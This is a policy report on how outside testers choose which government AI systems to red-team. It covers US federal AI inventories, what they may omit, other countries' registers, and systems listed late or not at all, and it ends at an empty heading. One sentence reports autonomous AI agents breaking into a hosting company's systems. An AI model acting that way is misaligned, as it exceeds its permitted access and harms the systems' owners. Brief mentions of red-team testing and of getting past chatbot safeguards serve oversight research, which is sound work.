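# Independent adversarial testing of AI systems used by governments: how the systems to be tested are chosen

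## Who tests government AI from outside, and why selection matters

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions from the public, select benefit claims for investigation, identify people from photographs, and do a lot of routine office work. In the United States alone, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In independent adversarial testing, someone who answers to neither the agency nor its supplier tries to make such a system fail and records what happens. There is only enough money, time and permission for a few of these tests, so someone has to choose which systems to test, and that choice limits what anyone can conclude about the untested ones.

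### What counts as a government AI system

An AI system counts as government-deployed when a public body uses it in its own work, no matter who built it. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details of development. US agencies count *AI use cases* rather than systems. A use case is one purpose for which an agency uses AI, so a chatbot that staff use both to summarise letters and to draft contracts counts as two use cases. Each agency compiles its own *inventory*, or register, of its use cases.

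How much an outsider can test depends heavily on the kind of system. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot at America.gov that answers questions about federal services, and anyone with a browser could try it. The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a nonprofit, found that the first day's answers generally followed government records, even where those contradicted the president. When asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied on launch day that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. A day later it declined to answer the same question, and it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings. Results from even this easiest kind of outside test therefore apply only to the version tested on that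 day.

A fraud-risk score is much harder for outsiders to access. The software scores each benefit claimant, and officials investigate those with high scores. Claimants may never learn that the score exists, and there is no public web page where someone can enter a case and see the result. To test the software, an outsider needs a copy of the model, the agency's records, or an official willing to run invented cases.

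An officer using a face-recognition app photographs someone in the street, and the software searches a database for similar faces. The public encounters the system by being photographed, but cannot use it. A tester needs both the app and its database, because the same matching software can perform well on one collection of photographs and badly on another.

US federal rules presume that AI is *high-impact* when officials rely on it to detect fraud in public services or recognize faces in policing. The label covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and it triggers extra safeguards. In these examples, outsiders cannot try out the systems that have the most power over individuals.

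### How adversarial testing differs from other checks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls adversarial testing red-teaming. Its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes an organised search for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The mention of collaboration fits a company testing its own product better than an outsider, who may get no help from the developers.

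The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in which the red team played the enemy. Cybersecurity firms adopted it for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and watched three public events. They found that most red-teaming of generative AI, which produces text or images, follows four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can fix the faults and test later models.

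In practice the third step usually means typing prompts into a chatbot. CSET objects that this leaves out every AI system that does not take ordinary language as input. Neither the fraud score nor the face-recognition app takes prompts, so their testers have to alter records or photographs instead.

Adversarial testing of the fraud score differs from two other common checks, paper audits and accuracy benchmarks. In a paper audit, the auditor reads documents to see whether the agency assessed the system's effects before switching it on and whether the right official signed. In an accuracy benchmark, the evaluator runs the score on, say, ten thousand closed cases and counts how often it was right. An adversarial tester looks for cases the score gets wrong. She might invent pairs of claimants who differ only in nationality, leave a field blank, or check whether a change of address is enough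 to push an honest person to the top of the list.

A score can pass the first two checks and still fail the third, because a rare but serious error barely changes an average. A tester who searches for failures and finds ten has shown that they exist and how to trigger them, but not how often they occur in daily use. A test that finds no failures is also little evidence about the areas it didn't cover. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, describes a system that has been through red teaming as "safer" in the risk areas that the testers investigated, not "safe" in general.

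Agencies check their own systems too. Federal rules issued in 2025 require an agency to test a high-impact use before deployment and to write an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer must check. "Independent" here means that the reviewer works within the agency but took no part in developing the system. Such a reviewer often has better access than any outsider and knows the work officials use the system for. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that auditors inside an agency may lack independence or share the blind spots of the team under review. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists related complaints about in-house red teams at AI developers: the testers know too much about the system in advance, rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and are too similar to one another.

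MITRE's memo proposed that independent parties red-team every high-risk system before a federal agency buys it and again while it is in use. This would largely remove the need to choose which systems to test, at least among those labeled high-risk. The 2025 rules instead leave the testing to the agency.

### The kinds of outside tester

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Grade 0 is self-review, grade 1 is review by a second team in the same reporting line, and grade 2 is review by a separate organisation that the audited body pays. At grade 3, another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They place most third-party audits of algorithms today at grade 2.

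Independence depends only partly on money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators must also be able to select their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing as new versions appear, and probe a system hard without losing access to it. Among the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them were at best partly independent. The table applies the same concerns to government systems.

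| Outside tester | Who pays | Who picks the target | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | The legislature | Legislators, statutes, sometimes the head of the office | The agency, only with difficulty |
| Inspector general | The legislature | The inspector general, often after a request or complaint | The agency head, only in narrow cases |
| Evaluator under contract to the agency | The agency | The agency | The agency; the supplier, if its contract allows |
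| Public red-teaming exercise | Organisers and sponsors | Organisers, often from among volunteers | The system's owner |
| Academics | Universities and grant-makers | The researchers | The agency and the supplier, unless the system is open to the public |
| Campaign group | Donors and foundations | The group | The same |
| Journalists | The news outlet | Reporters and editors | The same |

Audit offices have the strongest legal position among outside testers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its work comes from committee requests and legal mandates, and its head, the Comptroller General, can also start research, as the Wikipedia article *Government Accountability Office* explains. If an agency withholds records, the federal statute *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the Comptroller General go to court for them. GAO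 staff can also attack systems themselves. In covert tests described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, they got past the safeguards of four commercial chatbots, though they tested the public products and not any agency's use of them. The weakness is in how targets are chosen, since a system may wait a long time for testing if no committee takes an interest in it.

Inspectors general are watchdogs who work inside a single agency but also report to Congress. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the agency head generally may not stop an audit. Inspectors general can investigate AI failures and judge whether the agency's internal checks are adequate, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out. This report counts them as outside testers because the officials who run the system cannot direct their findings.

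Evaluators under contract count as outsiders only to the extent that the contract leaves the verdict to them. They bring skills that audit offices often lack, but the agency chooses the system, writes the terms and may decide whether anyone sees the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal about AI companies, suggests that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop clients from choosing an auditor for its leniency, and that people who move between industry and auditing observe a cooling-off period. These remedies would carry over to government contracts, but none gives the evaluator a say in which system to test. Evaluators may also have little time. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices, according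 to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

Public red-teaming exercises involve many testers but few systems. Kennedy and colleagues describe one that a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, held with an unnamed US government partner at a security conference in October 2024. The organisers drew skilled red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier nationwide contest with 457 participants. Owners of AI models applied to take part, and four of them supplied the office software that was tested. Because owners volunteer their systems, those who expect an embarrassing result can avoid testing by not applying.

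Academics, campaign groups and journalists choose which systems to test, and the agency cannot cancel their projects. They do not fit well on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, because the audited body does not pay them but they have no enforceable right of access beyond what public-records law gives everyone. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. In practice, these testers choose systems that are open to the public, or systems whose documents have been leaked or released because of a court order or records request.

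### From ten systems to two

In a hypothetical example, a ministry runs ten AI systems and lists seven of them in a public register. A university team wants to know how many of the ten have a serious fault. The ten systems are the *target population*, the set the team wants to draw a conclusion about. The register is the *sampling frame*, the list from which the team picks systems. *Coverage* is the share of the target population that appears in the frame, here 70 percent.

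Suppose that four of the ten systems have a serious fault, two among the three unlisted systems and two among the seven on the register. One of the faulty listed systems is a fraud-risk score that the register describes as a tool for checking data quality. The team is looking for systems that affect people's rights, so it passes over that entry. Six candidates remain, and the team can run only three tests. It picks the three systems that affect the most people, including the other faulty listed system, but one supplier then refuses access.

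| Stage | Systems left | Of these, faulty |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 10 | 4 |
| Listed | 7 | 2 |
| Correctly described | 6 | 1 |
| Chosen | 3 | 1 |
| Accessible, and so tested | 2 | 1 or 0 |

In fractions, 7/10 × 6/7 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 2/10. Together the steps remove eight of the ten systems, though no single step looks drastic. If the supplier that refuses owns the faulty system, the team finds no faults in its two tests; otherwise it finds a fault in one of them. In fact, four of the ten systems are faulty, but the team could not work that out from either result. This is *selection bias*, the error that arises when the systems tested differ systematically from those not tested.

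The team used *purposive selection*, which means it chose systems by judgement. This is a sensible way to find the faults that could hurt the most people, but a poor way to estimate how common faults are. To estimate that, the team could draw a *probability sample*, in which every listed system has a known, nonzero chance of being picked. If it draws three of the seven systems by lot, each has a 3/7 chance, or about 43 percent. This includes the mislabelled fraud score, because descriptions don't affect the draw. With full access, the share of faulty systems in the sample averages 2/7, or 29 percent, over all 35 possible draws.

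The 29 percent figure is correct for the register but too low for the ministry as a whole. The three unlisted systems cannot be drawn, so even testing all seven listed ones would give the same figure. A lottery also does not help with the supplier that refuses. The example assumes that unlisted systems are faulty more often than listed ones. They might instead be small and harmless, in which case a figure based on the register would make the ministry look worse than it is. The team cannot tell which is true from the register alone.

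In practice, testers do not always start from a list. The people who questioned America.gov on its first day needed only a browser, not an inventory entry or permission. Outsiders can find and use public systems like this on their own, which skews outside testing towards chatbots. A fraud score or a police app usually has to pass every stage.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors state, in each important record, the population it came from and what they excluded, with a reason for each kind of exclusion. The university team could report that it considered seven listed systems, set four aside and lost one to a refusal, but it could not report the three systems it had never heard of.

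## What inventories must list and what they may leave out

Anyone choosing US federal AI systems to test will probably start with the inventories that agencies publish each year. An executive order and an act of Congress require agencies to compile them, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, writes the instructions. Those instructions let agencies leave out a good deal, so even an inventory that follows every rule would cover only some of the AI systems the federal government runs.

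### From the 2020 order to the 2025 guidance

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), in December 2020. According to the inventory page of OPM, the government's personnel office, agencies must list their current and planned uses of AI, except those that are classified or sensitive, and share the list with the public and other agencies "to the extent practicable". Congress later made the inventory a legal requirement through the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023.

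OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110*, issued in August 2024, required agencies to submit figures on the uses they did not have to list individually. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* has no such requirement. It calls for an inventory, a shared list of everyday commercial uses, and a report on any waivers from the safeguards for high-impact AI.

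Internal guidance from June 2025, which FedScoop obtained, gave agencies until 4 November to send their inventories to OMB and until 2 December to publish them. A 43-day government shutdown intervened, and OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026.

### Who must report, and what counts as AI

Executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators must inventory their AI uses. The 2020 order did not cover the regulators, but the current rules do, under OMB's 2025 memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* is one result. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB so and post a notice on its website, so testers can distinguish it from an agency that has not reported.

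The legal definition of an agency covers only the executive branch and the independent regulators, so it excludes Congress and the courts. It also excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the District of Columbia, the US territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including some defence laboratories. State governments are not federal agencies either, even where they run programmes with federal money, so a team looking for all the AI used to decide Americans' benefits would need other lists as well.

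What belongs in an inventory also depends on OMB's definition of AI, which covers all machine learning, even simple models. The definition excludes "robotic process automation", which repeats scripted office steps, and other software that follows only rules written by people. Suppose one agency scores benefit claims by adding up points that its officials chose, and another uses software that learns the points from past fraud cases. Only the second score belongs in the inventory, though either could lead to investigations of honest claimants.

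An agency must report a qualifying use whether it built the AI or bought it, and whether the AI stands alone or sits inside a larger system. When in doubt, it should include the use. Each entry carries one of four stages:

- *Pre-deployment*: the agency is still developing or acquiring the AI.
- *Pilot*: the agency has put it into limited trial use.
- *Deployed*: the agency has authorised it or is using it in its work.
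- *Retired*: the agency listed it the year before and has since dropped it. It must appear as retired once and can then disappear from the list.

The stage of each listed use matters to a tester as much as the total number of uses. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put retired uses at roughly 9 percent of the 2025 inventory. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. Only about a third of the listed uses, then, are in full operation. A sample drawn from all the entries would include many systems that are still in pilot or pre-deployment and a few that have been retired.

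Pilots may already affect real people, but OMB exempts them from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. People who encounter the AI should be able to opt out "when possible". Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about testing and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so testers may learn less about a pilot than about a deployed system, even though a test could change the pilot more easily.

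### Everyday uses on a shared list

OMB decided that agencies could not practicably write a separate entry for every commercial product with some AI inside. It named 20 common uses that an agency can report collectively, once for the whole agency, by certifying that they exist:

| Kind of work | Uses that agencies may report collectively |
|---|---|
| Writing and reading | First drafts; improving written text; summarising long reports; AI tools in word processors |
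| Meetings and time | Scheduling; tracking time spent on tasks; transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews |
| Information and data | Sorting incoming email; searching agency information; charts and other visuals; tailored news digests |
| Public affairs | Editing images and video; managing social media posts |
| Computing | Writing code; security controls for information systems; internal help-desk tickets; unlocking phones by face |
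| Travel and supplies | Planning routes; booking accommodation; cataloguing items in a storage room |

The Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. OMB still put both on its list because OMB reasoned that the statute did not allow agencies to omit such uses entirely.

These categories describe tasks, but the risk of a task depends on where it is performed. Most of the uses look harmless, and few outsiders would use one of their limited tests on a storage-room catalogue or a summary of a staff meeting. But a summary of an interview with someone seeking benefits could omit the sentence on which the claim depends. OMB still requires agencies to report any high-impact use individually, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did list "Summarization of Clinical Data" as one. This safeguard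 works only if someone at the agency has looked at the particular use and recognised it as high-impact.

A collective line can also cover many users. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reported. The guidance does not require agencies to say how many people use a product on the shared list. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* still gives estimated licence counts for each category, so a tester can at least see where use is heaviest.

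### What agencies need not report at all

The Department of Defense, the largest federal department, files no inventory, and neither do the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, broadly a computer system used for intelligence, military or classified work. This exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so a civilian agency could list commercial image-recognition software for one purpose and leave out the same software for another.

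The exclusion for research is harder to apply. Agencies need not list AI that they use for basic or applied research, but the 2025 guidance requires them to list it if the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations. A laboratory can probably leave out a model that it trains to classify galaxies, but it probably has to list one meant to schedule the agency's own telescope.

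The length of an inventory can depend heavily on whether it includes research uses. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, though a spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its previous list. The Department of Energy's inventory also grew in 2023, after what the department called a clarification of what counted as research, and shrank the following year.

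### What the public version may omit

Agencies file one inventory with OMB and publish another. In the first, they indicate whether each use case should be withheld from the public, so OMB can see entries that outside testers cannot. An agency may leave a use case out of the public inventory if publishing it would conflict with the law or governmentwide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must remove those and publish the rest.

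The guidance also bars agencies from withholding a use on the grounds that the public never deals with it directly. They may not withhold one to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. These limits are sensible, but each agency judges its own compliance. Commenting on an earlier round of inventories, John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that the public "can't easily test those withholdings" as it can under freedom-of-information law.

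The guidance does not require an agency to publish how many uses it has withheld, but the rules on waivers let readers work out part of that number. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular high-impact use, and the agency must then publish a summary. If the agency has withheld the use, it must still include it in a public count of uses with waivers. An agency that reports five uses with waivers and describes three has therefore withheld two, but the count does not include withheld uses without waivers.

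The table follows some hypothetical uses through both filters.

| Hypothetical use | In OMB's copy | In the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Army software that predicts engine failures | No | No |
| Civilian agency's AI within a classified network | No | No |
| University-style research with no planned agency use | No | No |
| Eligibility software that follows only hand-written rules | No, because it is not AI under the definition | No |
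| Transcription of staff meetings | As part of a collective line | As part of a collective line |
| Investigative tool that a disclosure exemption protects | Yes | Partly or not at all |
| Fraud score that software learned from past cases | Yes | Yes |

An outside tester gets a full individual entry only in the case shown in the last row. In addition to these lawful omissions, agencies make unlawful ones. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's own minimal standards.

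### What an entry tells a tester

The 2025 guidance lists 23 general fields, though not all of them are required for every use. Deployed high-impact uses have nine additional fields, which cover risk. Several fields would help someone decide what to test and prepare the test.

| Field | How a tester could use it |
|---|---|
| Stage of development | Set aside planned and retired uses |
| Vendor and system name | Identify the supplier; find the same product at other agencies |
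| Outputs | Work out what a harmful error would look like |
| Training and evaluation data | Look for groups or situations that the data may not cover |
| Demographic variables in the model | Invent pairs of cases that differ in one of them |
| High-impact status | Pick out uses with serious effects on rights or safety |
| Pre-deployment testing and independent review | Find uses that the agency has not checked, or says it has |
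| Appeal process | Learn whether people can contest results, and perhaps look for past errors |

The inventory field on demographic variables covers only those the model uses explicitly. A fraud-scoring model that does not use ethnicity as an input could still treat ethnic groups differently if it uses postcodes, so a blank field does not justify skipping a paired test.

For most of the risk fields, agencies choose from set answers. An agency reports whether it tested the AI before deployment, but it does not have to report what the test consisted of, how often the AI was wrong, or for whom. The guidance also has no fields for the model's version, the score at which officials act, or the number of people affected. The university team in the earlier example could not have identified the three systems that affected the most people from the federal inventory alone. The team would also need other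 sources to learn whether the supplier's contract allows outside testing and whether the agency could provide a safe copy.

Inventories would still have these gaps if agencies complied fully. In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). However, the entries gave little detail on how immigration enforcement tools performed.

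Many agencies leave inventory fields blank. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. Only a little over 1,600 of the roughly 3,600 entries gave details of who had developed the AI. FedScoop quoted Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, as saying that Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. She said the department might be taking the same care but publishing less about it.

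Agencies may also delete each use's identification number, which is meant to identify the use from year to year even if its name changes, from the public version. Without it, a tester who finds a fault one year may struggle to tell later whether the agency has retired the system or only renamed it. Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries by agency and name, and could pair just over 1,000.

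### What agencies reported for 2025

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a total of 3,611 use cases. Agencies labelled 445 of them, about 12 percent, as high-impact, and 215 of those were at Veterans Affairs. A tester who picked high-impact uses at random would therefore run nearly half of the tests on one department, largely because of how that department applies the label. Agencies listed another 110 uses separately because the rules presume them to be high-impact but the agencies judged that they were not.

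Five agencies supplied more than half of all entries:

| Agency | Use cases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 |
| NASA | 425 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 |
| Energy | 340 |
| Justice | 314 |

Brookings counted 41 agencies that reported, while Government Executive counted 56. Neither explains the difference, but the larger figure may include agencies that filed something other than individual use cases.

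They also disagree about growth. Government Executive reported an increase of 105 percent over 2024, while FedScoop and Brookings put it at nearly 70 percent. The reason is that the 2024 total changed after its first publication. OMB's first consolidated list for that year, which the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates to 16 December 2024, came out before several agencies had reported. Government Executive compared the new total with an early count of 1,757. FedScoop noted that an updated list held 2,133 uses. The arithmetic is:

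- 3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.06, an increase of about 105 percent
- 3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, an increase of about 69 percent

The second figure is better because the early count left out agencies that had missed the deadline, but it still overstates the growth in use. Without NASA in either year, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or by 51 percent, and other agencies may also have reported more fully than before. An inventory can grow because agencies use more AI or because they list more of what they already used, and the totals alone don't show how much of the growth comes from each.

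Agencies keep changing their inventories after publishing them. EPA, the environmental regulator, released its 2025 inventory on 10 February 2026 and posted revised files in April and May. Agencies had until 3 April to make their high-impact uses meet the minimum safeguards, and several edited their entries around that date. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security posted its update months later. Two teams that download "the 2025 inventory" in different months may be choosing from different lists, so a tester should record the download date and keep a copy.

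No guidance for a 2026 inventory appears to have been published by early December 2026. Some may exist unpublished, since the 2025 instructions first circulated inside the government. NASA's *AI Inventory* page mentions a submission "for 2026", but that may be the one due in the winter of 2025–26. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the Commerce Department now calls its page the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, so anyone collecting inventories from agency websites will need to search for both "AI" and "super intelligence".

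### How other registers draw the line

Other governments have made different choices about which systems belong on a public list.

| Register | Who reports | Which systems | What the public does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 35 of 2022 | City agencies | Algorithmic tools used in the past year that materially affect the public | Tools for internal management; basic software such as spellcheckers |
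| Dutch Algorithm Register | National and local public bodies | Algorithms, with priority for high-risk AI and others that affect people | Sensitive cases, for example in criminal investigation |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some of their agencies | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Exempt information, for example on national security |
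| Canada's federal AI register | Federal institutions | AI systems in development, in use or retired | In the first version, systems missing from the records it drew on |
| EU high-risk database | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk | Military systems; entries on policing, migration and border control |

In New York and the UK, an agency leaves a tool out of the register if it decides the tool has no material effect on the public. A US federal agency that makes the same judgement usually still has to list the use, but without the high-impact label, so an outsider can read the entry and disagree. The narrower registers save a tester from sifting through hundreds of office tools, but the tester can't see the agency's most debatable decisions.

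The Dutch and British registers also cover algorithms that do not learn from data, so either could list the hand-written points score that the US inventory leaves out. This makes them better sampling frames for studying automated decisions in general. Their weakness is that not every public body has to take part. The Dutch register opened in December 2022 without a statutory duty to publish, and the British standard is mandatory for central government but voluntary for local councils and police forces. New York law requires agencies to report every year, but only on tools they have already used, so a tool planned for next month need not appear.

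Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat published the first version of its AI register in November 2025. It compiled the entries from material that federal institutions had already produced, such as algorithmic impact assessments and answers to questions from Parliament. This method was quick, but it favours systems that someone had already asked about.

The EU database differs most from the US inventory on law enforcement. Under the AI Act, police, migration, asylum and border-control systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. In the United States, Brookings counted 170 published law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security. A European university or newspaper could not make a similar count from the public part of the EU database.

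The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these registration duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest. The Act as adopted also makes some providers register their conclusion that a system within a listed area is not high-risk, which gives outsiders a chance to question it. The Commission proposed dropping this duty.

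## Systems missing from the lists and how to estimate their number

OMB's exclusions account for only some of the AI systems missing from public lists. Agencies also omit uses that they are required to report. To find these omissions, an outsider has to compare the inventory with a second source, such as internal records, contracts or an auditor's survey. Such comparisons have found gaps at several agencies, though the gaps are harder to interpret than they seem from the headline numbers.

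### What comparisons with other records have found

The clearest US figures come from internal records on AI in immigration enforcement, which three advocacy groups, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, obtained through freedom-of-information litigation. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory of its parent department, Homeland Security, showed 23. If all 23 were among the 42, the inventory covered about 55 percent of ICE's tools and left out about 19.

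That may not be quite right, because Mackler gives totals rather than a list of matched names. The internal records may count tools where the inventory counts uses. ICE may also have had legal grounds to leave out some of the 19. Even so, a tester who relied on the public list in 2024 was probably choosing from not much more than half of ICE's tools.

According to the same records, the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had about 75 AI systems, 62 of them active. CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses, and Mackler says the figures have converged. (Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) gives 83 for CBP in the January 2026 inventory, presumably because that count includes uses at other stages.) The similar totals are only limited evidence that the public list is complete, because they compare systems active in 2024 with uses listed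 two years later. In the meantime, CBP could have retired some systems without ever listing them and added new ones, so the two sets could in principle have no entries in common.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides loans and advice to small firms, published no inventory until 12 March 2026. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, released that May, drew on interviews with SBA officials and internal documents. It found that SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, wrongly left it unreported through 2023, and stopped using it before it had appeared on any public list. In 2024, SBA drew up an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It did not, and officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. By March 2025, SBA had dropped, paused or never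 deployed each of the 21 uses.

SBA's first inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage and without end users, but did not include a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that SBA's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, while SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot appears to be covered by a $300,000 contract that SBA signed in January 2026 with Palantir, a data-analysis company. In July, SBA (2026) announced a new phase of the work to help it investigate and prosecute fraud.

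The inventories covered 2025, but Homeland Security's included a résumé-screening tool that ICE started using in January 2026. This weakens any argument SBA might make that a pilot begun the same month belonged in the next inventory.

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, asked 70 central government bodies to list the AI systems they were using and those they had experimented with in the past five years. All 70 responded, reporting 433 systems. Only 22 of these, or 5 percent, were in the public Algorithm Register. The auditors chose the bodies for their effect on citizens and businesses, excluded military and national security systems, and did not check whether the answers were correct or complete. The bodies may have overlooked some systems, in which case the register covered an even smaller share of the total.

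But 5 percent is not a measure of how often Dutch bodies broke the rules. Most of the systems they reported were not in use:

| Status | Systems reported |
|---|---|
| Experiment under way | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| In use | 120 |
| Unknown | 5 |

If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered 18 percent of the systems then operating. Many of the others did not have to be registered. In a written parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), State Secretary Szabó explained that government bodies need not register experiments with no effect on the public, or systems whose effect is mainly indirect. About two thirds of the 433 systems chiefly served internal processes, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit. Government policy also gave bodies until the end of 2025, more than a year after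 the survey, to register systems with a significant impact.

The most useful figure for a tester would be the share of the 30 systems rated high-risk by the bodies themselves that were registered. The 5 percent covers systems at every level of risk, so it doesn't show the share for high-risk systems alone.

Coverage outside central government also looks patchy. When the register reached 1,000 algorithms, the Dutch data protection authority found that more than half of municipalities and over three quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing (Privacy-Web, *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*). The authority called for a legal duty to register. Some of those bodies may have no algorithms, but the register doesn't distinguish them from bodies that have never checked.

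### Systems that appear late

Agencies eventually list some missing systems. In May 2025, ICE and CBP officers started using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, to identify people. Homeland Security first listed it about eight months later, on 28 January 2026, after leaving it out of an update published in the summer of 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 25 ICE uses in the January list that were not in the summer one. Some were new, and others, like Mobile Fortify, were listed late.

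The news site 404 Media revealed the existence of ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, long before the department listed it. In its January inventory, the department officially confirmed for the first time that the app used matching software from NEC, a Japanese technology company, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Until then, outsiders could not be sure which company's software to study. ICE classed the app as high-impact but had not finished its impact assessment or set up a way for people to appeal, so officers used it for months without those safeguards or a public entry that might have prompted an outside test.

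A list can also include a system but wrongly show it as not yet in use. ICE began using a translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the January 2026 inventory still listed the tool as pre-deployment, and that the Department of Homeland Security corrected this only in July 2026. A tester who excluded planned uses, normally a sensible step, would have missed a high-impact tool already in use.

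The department had reported AI uses late before. Its inspector general found in an audit published in early 2025 that officials had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. In November 2023, the department had added facial comparison and machine-learning uses to its inventory. *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (EPIC, 2023) quotes a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center who called the lack of promptness and completeness "concerning".

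Some delay is unavoidable with an annual list. Suppose an agency switches on one new system a month and publishes a perfect inventory every January. Right after publication no system is missing, but just before the next one 12 are, and the average over the year is about six. In general:

average number missing = new systems per year × average wait in years

If each system waited eight months, as Mobile Fortify did, the agency would have 12 × 8/12 = 8 systems missing at any given time. It would eventually list every one, so an auditor who checked for those systems a few years later would find none missing. A tester should therefore judge coverage by comparing the list on the day of selection with the systems in use that day.

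Agencies can also remove entries from their lists. In its July 2026 update, Homeland Security deleted the entry for AskTSA without giving a reason. AskTSA is an assistant that had helped airport-security staff sort public queries since December 2024. Because the department did not mark it as retired, readers can't tell whether the system is still running.

### Why agencies miss systems, and which ones they miss

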